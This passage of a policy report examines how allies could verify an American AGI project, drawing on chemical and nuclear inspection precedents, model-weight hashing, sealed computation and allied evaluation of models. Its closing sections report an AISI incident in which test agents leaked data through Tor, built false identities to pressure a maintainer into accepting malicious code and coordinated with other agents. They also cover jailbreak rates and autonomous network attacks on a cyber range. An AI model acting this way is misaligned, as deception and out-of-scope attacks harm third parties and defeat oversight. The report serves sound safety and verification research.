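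Sudan could have been the first country to face a challenge inspection. The United States concluded that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. In July 2026 Washington demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Other governments chose a milder procedure, in which the Council forwards a request for clarification and the accused state has ten days to respond. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Director-General said Sudan had still not sent enough detail. Neither article mentions a challenge request, and none was publicly known at the end of November. Former OPCW officials were still calling for an investigation, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure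 On Sudan* (2026).

Asada's chapter in Thakur and Haru suggests four reasons for this reluctance, drawing on American accusations against Iran. Inspectors might find nothing, and the public could take that as proof of innocence. The accused state might demand an inspection in return. The request could reveal the accuser's intelligence sources. The accuser may also have other interests in its relationship with the accused. A demand for a return inspection would be especially awkward for Washington, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Using that power would break the treaty, which contains no such exception.

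Allies would share some of these worries. An ally that depends on American protection may hesitate to accuse the United States, and a visit that finds nothing could weaken its case for later ones. Congress would probably also want a similar power to refuse reviewers at an AGI project. Private owners are another obstacle, since much of the project may run in company data centres. In chemical inspections, American officials need a warrant if a site's owner refuses to admit the inspectors. The United States could avoid this problem by writing access for reviewers into its contracts with those companies.

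Regular visits would let allies inspect the project without making an accusation. In 1989 British negotiators proposed an additional kind of chemical inspection that any state could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries rejected it as too similar to a challenge inspection, although the nuclear inspectorate later adopted something comparable. Allies could agree on a fixed number of visits a year and keep the right to demand more in an emergency.

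Either kind of visit needs preparation. According to the OPCW's Director-General, in May 2025, 51 members had not told the organisation where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. If allied reviewers had to wait for visas and security clearances after a suspicion arose, any deadline in their agreement would have little effect.

### Applying the measures to an AI site

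The Convention's protective measures were meant for factories, laboratories and military bases. The equivalents in the table are inferences about how each measure might work in an AI data centre or laboratory.

| Measure in the treaty | Version for an AI site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing papers | Clearing whiteboards, code and design documents from view | Staff can reveal a method in conversation |
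| Covering equipment | Covering cables, labels and unusual hardware | Lifting part of a cover shows little about the software inside |
| Logging off computers | Closing every screen except those needed for agreed checks | The computers are what reviewers came to inspect |
| Reporting only presence or absence | Reporting only whether a running model is on the list of tested models | Reviewers must trust the device that answers |
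| Choosing buildings at random | Choosing machines, running models or log entries at random | The host could change an item after the choice |
| Admitting one inspector | Sending one reviewer into the most sensitive area | Colleagues cannot check what that reviewer saw |
| Offering other proof | Offering a hash, a repeated test or an interview in place of a secret record | The two sides may disagree about what is enough |

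Logging off computers is the measure that would transfer worst to AI sites. In a chemical plant, most of the evidence is in tanks, pipes and samples, so inspectors can do much of their work with the screens off. At an AI site, nearly all the evidence is on computers, so logging everything off would end the inspection. Covering equipment would do far less harm, but it would also achieve less than in a chemical plant. An inspector who sees part of a machine may recognise that it is not a chemical reactor, but a server running an untested model looks the same as one running a tested model.

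Random choice suits a data centre because its rows of similar machines resemble storage bunkers, where the workshop thought the method worked best. But a host could load the approved model onto a machine as soon as reviewers chose it. To prevent this, the host should hand over the hashes of all running models before reviewers choose, and reviewers should examine the chosen machines at once. Random choice is less suitable for research teams doing different kinds of work, just as it was for the 15-room laboratory. For these teams, reviewers could first see a list of every project with the sensitive details masked, then choose which to examine.

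Yes-or-no analysis might work better on models than on chemicals. Chemical inspectors compare a sample with a list of forbidden substances, so a new substance passes as harmless. Reviewers could compare a running model with a list of permitted models, so that any unknown model would fail the check. Before relying on the device that makes this comparison, they should test it on one file that is on the list and one that is not. This would avoid the doubt chemical analysts had about whether their machine was working.

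A hash comparison also meets Trapp's conditions for technical evidence, because it bears directly on the question, others can repeat it, and both sides know what counts as a match. Tests for dangerous abilities are less likely to meet them, since the results depend on how the testers question the model, and governments may disagree about which score is too high. The host could report only a yes-or-no result from such a test, but that would hide the detail reviewers need to interpret the score.

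Sending in a single reviewer protects model weights better than research methods, because one expert could memorize the methods. A host could therefore admit one person to the machine room more safely than to a meeting of its researchers. Allies would also have to agree on whom to send, since the other governments would rely on that person's account.

The duty to offer other proof may be the most useful part of managed access for an AGI project. If the host refuses to show what a military unit has asked a model to do, it could still show who approved the work, that the unit used a tested model, and that the unit's access expired on the date the host gave. A duty to make "every reasonable effort" would leave much to argue about, so the agreement could list acceptable substitutes for each kind of record in advance. As in chemical inspections, the reviewers' report could record what they asked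 for and what they received.

### Chemicals leave traces and files may not

A state facing a chemical weapons inspection may have about 120 hours between learning the location and letting inspectors in. Asada cites the view, which other experts share, that this delay is tolerable because production equipment is so hard to clean. Modern instruments could find traces of a chemical weapon in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning, provided that inspectors could reach the vessel.

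A host with 120 hours' warning could delete an undeclared model, overwrite the storage and load a tested model in its place. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so reviewers could not tell from the weights whether anyone had copied them. A copy could leave through a network cable or in someone's pocket, and guards watching lorries at the gate would miss it. Network and storage systems may record such events, but only if logging was switched on and nobody has altered the logs.

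Allies therefore cannot rely on an inspection that starts after a suspicion arises. Records have to be kept continuously, in a form that the host cannot secretly change, so that visiting inspectors can check them against the machines. Some physical evidence would still survive a few days' warning, because a host could not easily remove thousands of chips or disguise a large building's electricity supply. This evidence could reveal unexplained computing capacity, but not which model had used it.

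### The Uppsala proposal

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reached a similar conclusion using Uppsala University's data on arms control. Their paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examines 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 to work out what an AI treaty among many countries would need. It does not address whether states would sign one.

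Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that who inspects is closely linked to how many states take part. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used inspectors from an institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The researchers argue that a neutral body avoids the difficulty of organising hundreds of mutual inspections and produces findings that are harder to dismiss as political.

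An arrangement between one host and a handful of allies falls between these cases. It could work without a large institution, but findings from a joint office might carry more weight in Washington than a complaint from one government. The figures describe past treaty arrangements but don't measure which kind of inspector caught more cheating.

The proposal has three layers. The first is a permanent network that collects data on electricity use, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and whatever developers volunteer to report. In the second, inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a state's request, and the most important facilities routinely. In the third, an unexplained pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections have gone unused when a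 great power backs the violator.

The chemical weapons record cannot confirm that explanation, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection of any state, with or without a patron. Asada's reasons would also discourage requests against a state without a patron. Still, automatic triggers would suit allied oversight, where the host is itself the great power, and would let an ally begin an inspection without revealing its intelligence.

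It would be hard to set an inspection trigger based on computing totals, because even an honest training run can exceed its declared total by half. A threshold of 20 per cent above the declared total would therefore send inspectors to honest projects, while a threshold of 50 per cent could miss a hidden run half the size of the declared one. A mismatched hash would be a clearer trigger, because an honest project should be able to explain any mismatch from its own records. The source of the data also matters, because allies that make chips or chip-making equipment can count some exports themselves but would depend on the United States for electricity data from American sites.

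Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list three ways the comparison with arms control fails. One is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. This slightly overstates the difference, because some chemicals used as weapons also have civilian uses. Sudan's army, for example, has been accused of using chlorine, a common industrial chemical. The Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its intended purpose, so its inspectors already have to judge whether a legitimate substance is meant for a prohibited use. Inspectors at an AI site would face that problem with almost every machine.

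Staffing is another problem. Inspectors at the chemical and nuclear agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits inspectors' tenure to seven years. Its Director-General reported in 2025 that this limit made it harder to keep the skills needed for challenge inspections, and that rehiring former inspectors had noticeably helped.

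The 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work because the weapons have changed little, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Allies could therefore put the right of access and the duty to offer other proof in the main agreement, and list permitted models, approved devices and acceptable substitutes in an annex that both sides revise every few months.

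## Nuclear verification methods that confirm a claim and hide the design

Chemical inspectors can learn a lot while the host keeps sensitive equipment covered. Nuclear inspectors have a harder task when they try to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, because the warhead itself is secret. A detailed measurement of its radiation could help another country build a copy. Reviewers of an AGI project would have a similar problem, because they would need to identify model weights without seeing them. Since the 1990s, weapons laboratories and universities have worked on ways to answer one question about a secret object without revealing anything else.

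### Measuring a warhead behind an information barrier

An information barrier is a device, with rules for its use, that measures a secret object and reveals only what the parties have agreed to share. The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, designed one for plutonium from nuclear weapons. Its members were the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material around the world.

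Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) describe such a system in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. The host puts a closed container in a shielded chamber. One detector counts neutrons, and another measures the energies of gamma rays, which differ between types of plutonium. Computers in a shielded cabinet process the measurements and show the inspector only yes-or-no results on whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the plutonium weighs more than an agreed amount.

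The rest of the design limits what could leak. Secret data stay in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The software is on chips that nobody can rewrite, and operators have a few switches instead of a keyboard. If someone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a security circuit cuts the power, which erases the data. Inspectors can also run the system in an open mode on samples that are not secret and see all the raw data. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so inspectors have some reason to expect that it works the same way on a secret object.

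### Checking attributes or matching a template

The Trilateral design checks attributes, which are properties that any warhead of the relevant kind should have. It does not need a genuine warhead for comparison, but anything with the right properties passes. A host could present a heavy enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium and keep the real warhead elsewhere.

Template matching compares each container with a reference warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, judge this harder to carry out than checking attributes, but harder to fool in important cases. The difficulty is finding the reference. Inspectors might pick a warhead from a missile on active duty, assuming that a country would not arm its missiles with fakes, and then guard it between inspections. Without a trustworthy reference,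 a perfect match proves little. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues of Sandia National Laboratories point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the host's items could all match because every container is empty.

### Why both sides struggle to trust one device

When a barrier shows only a light, the host worries that the device secretly records the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. Either side could alter the device if left alone with it. After the device has measured a real warhead, the host will also refuse to let the inspector take away the part that handled the data.

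The Trilateral Initiative did not solve this problem. The initiative held 98 joint events in six years, and its members drafted a model agreement for inspections, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). But Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, listed authenticating instruments among its unresolved issues, as the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation reports in *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). By 2002 new governments in Washington and Moscow had declared the project a success and ended it, and neither ever negotiated an agreement to use the system. Work on the device continued, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF used American money to build a complete version, which it demonstrated in 2009, according to Smith and Macarthur (2019) in *AVNG*, a bibliography named after the device.

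Secrecy also made the equipment harder to repair. American laboratories had built two earlier prototypes, and both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested sending error codes to a screen that only the host could read, through a one-way link that would stop the host from tampering with the measurement. They also described a tool that imitates a detector's electrical pulses, so that an inspector could test the electronics without relying on the host's samples.

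Britain and Norway designed a device together to address the problem. Their collaboration began in 2007 and was the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Each country built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010) describes how inspectors could check the device. Before a measurement, they may choose any module for the host to replace, and then take the removed one apart. After a measurement, they may examine every module except the one that processed the data. The host cannot know beforehand which parts the inspectors will examine, so rigging any of them is risky.

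In a 2009 exercise, the prototypes identified radioactive cobalt, which stood in for plutonium. The partners then adapted the device for plutonium, tested it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. Their follow-up paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), calls the device a research tool and warns that it would be hard to use in a real inspection.

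A 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norwegians as the inspectors, showed that inspectors need more than a good detector. The hosts would not discuss how they had built the warhead containers, and the inspectors could not move freely around the building. They could not tell whether the hosts might fool the detector, and left without a suitable plan for using it. An allied reviewer would have the same problem if they received a trustworthy answer from one server but did not know how it connected to the rest of the data centre.

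The 2015 paper also distinguishes trust, which is a belief about another country's intentions, from confidence, which depends on evidence. One state may trust another and still have no way to notice if the other's behaviour changes. Allied governments could easily be in that position with an American AGI project.

### A measurement that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers complicate inspections and are hard to certify and authenticate. Their alternative uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

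Glaser and Goldston introduce the idea with marbles. Peggy has two cups that hold the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Victor without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 30. Peggy puts 70 marbles into each of two bags while Victor isn't looking. Victor decides which bag to combine with which cup, and counts 100 marbles both times. He knew the total would be 100 if Peggy was honest, so he learns nothing about how many marbles each cup holds. If the cups held 30 and 35, Peggy could prepare bags of 70 and 65, but Victor would have an even chance of pairing each bag with the wrong cup. Over five rounds with fresh bags, her chance of going undetected would fall to 1 in 32.

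The warhead version replaces marbles with neutrons. Its detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes have no electronics for either side to tamper with, and can record several exposures in a row. The steps below follow the three researchers' 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, with details from *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016).

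1. The two sides agree on a total number of bubbles, which is the number each detector would record if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
2. The host privately exposes sets of detectors to the negative of the reference warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead blocks many neutrons, the detector starts with many bubbles.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the warheads and the energy of the neutrons, then decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item.
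4. The host exposes every item to the neutron source while both sides measure its output.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. For a genuine item, the negative and the new image add up to the agreed total everywhere, apart from random variation.
6. The inspector picks some detectors to clear and use again, to check that they work properly.

Even the random variation in the bubble counts reveals nothing. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. The final counts therefore vary exactly as they would if no warhead had been there.

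Philippe and colleagues also calculated how likely a cheating host would be to escape detection. Suppose the host presents ten items, one genuine reference and nine fakes. Its best strategy is to prepare nine detector sets that match the fakes and one that matches the reference. All ten will match only if the inspector happens to pair the reference with the set that matches it, a one in ten chance. If the test misses 10 per cent of mismatches, the host escapes with a probability of 1/10 + (0.1 × 9/10), or 19 per cent. A second independent round would cut this to under 4 per cent.

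The 2014 results were computer calculations. Philippe and colleagues then ran the first experiment, at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, with small cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. They used seven detectors, one angle, one neutron energy and about 1,200 bubbles in total. The genuine arrangement gave a flat result. Three fakes, made by reversing the pattern left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one, were clearly distinguishable. A fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, differed by an amount that chance alone would produce 1.3 per cent of the time. If the two sides had agreed to reject only results with a probability below 1 per cent, that fake would have passed. The experiment used no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but provides little evidence about warheads.

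Later work has tried to make the comparison more sensitive to materials. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes simulations in which lower-energy neutrons are used to compare hollow spheres. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a laboratory test of a different technique that can distinguish isotopes of the same element.

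Marleau and colleagues point out that any system of this kind protects the secret only when the test succeeds. If the host places a warhead slightly out of line, its edges show up in the bubbles. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors still hold the complete negative image. Small errors too faint to notice in one test could also add up over many. Glaser and Goldston propose that the inspector first photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host then privately checks the detectors for leaked information and releases them, and the inspector uses the photographs to confirm that the host has not altered the detectors.

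Marleau and colleagues nevertheless consider the inspector's late choice valuable with any kind of detector. They also note that zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography are designed to convince only the participant, because a transcript shown to anyone else could be forged. But in arms control, other governments also want to know that the two sides did not fake the result. Several allies overseeing a project together would have the same need, so more than one of them should make the random choices.

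### Short-notice visits to enrichment plants

Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. In the early 1980s, through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, the countries that had developed them, including the United States, Japan, Australia and the three behind the European company Urenco, agreed with the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom on how to inspect centrifuge plants. Plant owners feared that inspectors allowed near the machines would learn how to build them. Inspectors worried that if they stayed outside, they would miss a switch to weapons-grade production.

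Under the compromise, inspectors worked mostly outside the centrifuge halls, but could enter them a limited number of times a year, within about two hours of asking. Inside, they followed an agreed route and looked for changes to pipes and equipment that weapons-grade production would require. The centrifuges' casings hid the most sensitive parts. The short notice was useful because undoing such changes would take longer than two hours.

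These visits covered plants that a state had declared. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The IAEA's Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes two hours' if they are already on the site. A state can ask for managed access to protect technology or commercial secrets, as under the chemical treaty, but the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

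The cables between chips in a data centre are somewhat like the pipes in a nuclear facility. Training a very large model requires fast connections between thousands of chips, while a small group of chips can run a finished model and send out text over a slow connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections so that chips in a group of, for example, 128 can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. In an American project, this would suit a site that the host declares is for running models, although it could not show which model was running.

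### Fingerprints for model weights

Comparing hashes of the tested model and the model in use works like template matching, with the tested model as the reference. It is simpler than comparing warheads because copies of a file are identical, so the two sides do not have to agree on how much random variation to allow. A failed match shows only that the files differ, whereas a failed neutron test can expose part of a warhead's design. Reviewers can also establish the reference better, because they can test that model themselves, while nuclear inspectors cannot open the reference warhead.

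Requiring an exact hash match can be too strict. Developers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The host would need to register each version and have reviewers test it, or at least test how far it differs from the original. The hash should also cover the instructions, tools and safety filters around the model, since the same weights could behave differently without them.

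A harder problem is that the host's computer might return a hash it had stored earlier. Allies could prevent this by making a late choice, as the nuclear inspector does. On the day of the check, a reviewer picks a random number. The server in use and a jointly sealed machine holding the tested copy each compute a hash of that number combined with the weights. Matching hashes show that both machines have access to the same weights, and the hashes can't be used to recover them.

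But the server might keep the tested model in storage and answer users with a different one. Ruling this out requires tying the hash to the numbers the chip uses in its calculations, which is the purpose of attestation.

### Sealed computation

Some AI chips have a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment, that hides the data inside it from the computer's owner. Nvidia calls its version Confidential Computing. In a sealed test, the host and the allies would approve the test software. The host would then load encrypted weights, the allies would load encrypted questions, and the chip would sign a statement of which software and weights it used. Only the agreed result would leave the protected area. If the deployed server signed a similar statement, reviewers could confirm that it ran the same weights. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available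 soon.

The information barrier projects suggest why a version of the sealed AI test that could resist a determined state will be harder to build. The Trilateral designers removed every function they could to make the device easier to check, and Britain and Norway had only a research tool after eight years of work on a fairly simple machine. A sealed AI test has to run the whole model on some of the most complex chips in the world. The host's own industry may also control the attestation, since an American company may have designed the chip and hold its signing keys.

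One answer is to leave the complex chip alone and put the checks in a separate, simpler processor beside it. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier in the discussion of secure testing work this way. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the host declared, and its casing could destroy the chip if anyone opened it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Allies could help design the processor, build some of the units and choose others at random to take apart, as Britain and Norway planned to do with their modules.

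Mathematical proofs could reduce the need to trust hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents and tests a way for a developer to prove that it ran a model correctly. To keep the proof lightweight, the developer has to disclose some of the model's internal values, so the method is not zero-knowledge. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes working software that lets states prove facts about their warhead inventories without publishing them. The software has so far been tested in simulation, and it combines hash functions so that each side has to trust only one of them.

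Daley cites minimal-disclosure research that also measures how much information a check leaks. Daley adds that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal under stated assumptions, but does not determine who should settle a dispute over ambiguous evidence.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines technical checks with evidence from people. The working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and considers rival states and projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Verifiers would have to confirm that the declared work is what the host claims and passes the required tests, and that no undeclared work exists at known or hidden sites. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

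| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but they need vetted designs and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Proposed; some versions could fit existing chips |
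| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers re-run samples of declared work and check that the total explains the power used | Proposed, with early laboratory measurements |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up, though their effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews | Reviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents exist, but staff may lie |
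| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | In use for other purposes, but hard to share or confirm |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Much remains to be done on power meters, which record how much electricity a cluster uses but not the number formats or data behind its calculations. The host can choose these so that hidden work uses little power. Verifiers could re-run declared work on their own chips to learn how much power it should need. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the answer depends on the chip, its software and its cooling, and states that "no verifier can do this today."

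The layers that rely on people are available sooner, but they are less independent than they look. If three independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would expose it 78 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because an engineer who is loyal to the project may both refuse to report a violation and lie about it in an interview. An ally caught spying on an American project could lose its access. Whistleblowing would also need a legal basis, since American staff might break secrecy laws by talking to foreign officials. The agreement could name certain allied reviewers as lawful recipients of reports.

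Baker's 2023 history gives some reason to start before the verification technology is ready. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects, which could involve national AI safety institutes, and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. In an alliance, the host could put one tested model on such a cluster and let allied engineers try to break the hash check, the sealed test and the chip records. Meanwhile, reviewers would use interviews and documents to check the rest of the project.

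## Letting allied evaluators test a model they cannot copy

Sealed chips and network taps may not yet withstand a determined government, but an allied institute can already test an American model without holding its weights, as AISI regularly does. The institute runs a program that sends a task to the model on the developer's servers. The model replies with text, such as a command to scan a network. The program runs the command on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit on time or computing. Developers call a model that works this way an AI agent.

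AISI's cyber tests use virtual machines in the institute's own research environment, so the institute controls what the agent can reach while the developer controls the model. Every message passes through the developer's servers, so the developer could read the test as it runs unless the two sides agree otherwise.

According to AISI, the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. The nearest precedent for testing between allied governments is the April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes to test advanced models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. AISI lists two results, joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Both models belonged to companies, so the agreement never had to cover a model that the US government wanted to keep secret.

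### What the two sides settle before the first run

The institute first has to choose which model to ask for and when. AISI usually asks shortly before a public launch, which would be too late for an AGI project that uses its models internally first. An allied institute could instead ask for access when the project first proposes to let its staff use a model, and again after any substantial further training.

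The two sides also decide which safeguards stay on. Developers protect public models with classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and replies. AISI has developers switch off their cyber classifiers to measure what the model can do for someone who gets past them. Testing with the classifiers on measures how hard it is to get past them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success if every attempt were independent, although OpenAI also monitors risky accounts. AISI had found a way to jailbreak all 22 models it had tested when the business magazine Raconteur profiled it.

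Allies need to test the model both with and without safeguards, but testing without them is probably more useful for a government project. The project's staff may well work with an unfiltered model, and the greatest dangers to allies come from what that model can do.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. An allied institute has good reason to ask for the complete reasoning. For example, AISI could report after its July tests that an agent had considered adopting a new false identity, which a record of its actions alone would not have shown. The reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, so evaluators also need the record of actions. A host that will not send the reasoning abroad could let evaluators read it on a screen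 at the project.

AISI designs its own tests, sometimes with outside help. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute moved beyond short hacking puzzles because they are unrealistic, fairly simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. It now also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive software. AISI argued in 2024 that government evaluators have the expertise to use national security information in their tests, which few private testers could do.

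It is harder to decide whether the developer should see a test first. Secrecy keeps the developer from training the model to fail the test, but the developer's review can catch mistakes, and AISI's tests have contained some serious ones. The institute could show the developer an older test of the same kind and have another allied agency review the new one. Even then, the developer could learn the test as soon as it runs, because the messages go through its servers. The agreement would have to forbid the developer from reading them, or the institute would have to use each test only once.

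The same messages could reveal information about the ally. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent working inside one of the institute's isolated test systems identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the model behind such an agent ran on a foreign government's servers, that government could read the same details.

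Finally, an allied institute should insist on keeping its own transcripts (full records of what each agent wrote and did), or at least on permanent access to a copy that the host cannot alter. AISI keeps the transcripts of its tests and chooses what to publish. Raconteur counted only two detailed published evaluations for the 22 models. AISI also lists sharing findings with allies among its tasks. Access has to last because evaluators often learn what to look for only after a test is over. In July 2026, AISI found most of the misconduct in its tests by going back through runs that had already finished.

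### The runs of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

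AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it described. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

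The institute identified several causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and nobody had told them not to use the open internet or deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. No monitor was watching the runs live. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world.

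OpenAI describes another case in which its testing partner Irregular meant to keep an evaluation off the internet, but an error in the test environment left a connection open. A host could reasonably refuse to supply a model without safeguards to an institute that cannot contain it. An agreement should therefore settle in advance which networks a test can reach, who watches it live, and who can stop it. Both sides could have that last power, since the developer can cut off the model and the institute can shut down the virtual machines.

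AISI has since promised finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Its next major cyber test used some of these precautions. The agents had no internet connection, and according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI separately monitored their actions to keep them within the limits of the test.

### Zero Energy

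On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a range with stronger security than earlier ones and no planted way in. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

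Zero Energy represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. The network has separate domains for corporate staff, management and research, each with its own accounts and permissions. Its defences include a single sign-on system, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The fullest press account is Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

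Each agent began on a virtual machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's domains. AISI told it to obtain the password hash of the main administrator in the research domain and gave it no hints. Windows stores passwords as hashes, and an attacker who steals one can often log in with it without knowing the password. A run succeeded only if the agent returned the correct hash, so scoring required no judgement.

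| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes in its fastest run, which cost about $50, estimated at OpenAI's public prices. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

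These results surprised the people who had built the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the goal. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

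The test shows that a foreign institute can learn something important about an American model without its weights. OpenAI had already rated both models "critical", the highest cyber risk level in its own safety framework. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) notes that the British results support that rating. Without AISI, Britain would have had only OpenAI's own assessment.

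AISI listed many limits on what the results mean:

- The models ran without their cyber safeguards. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and requires separate verification for cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.
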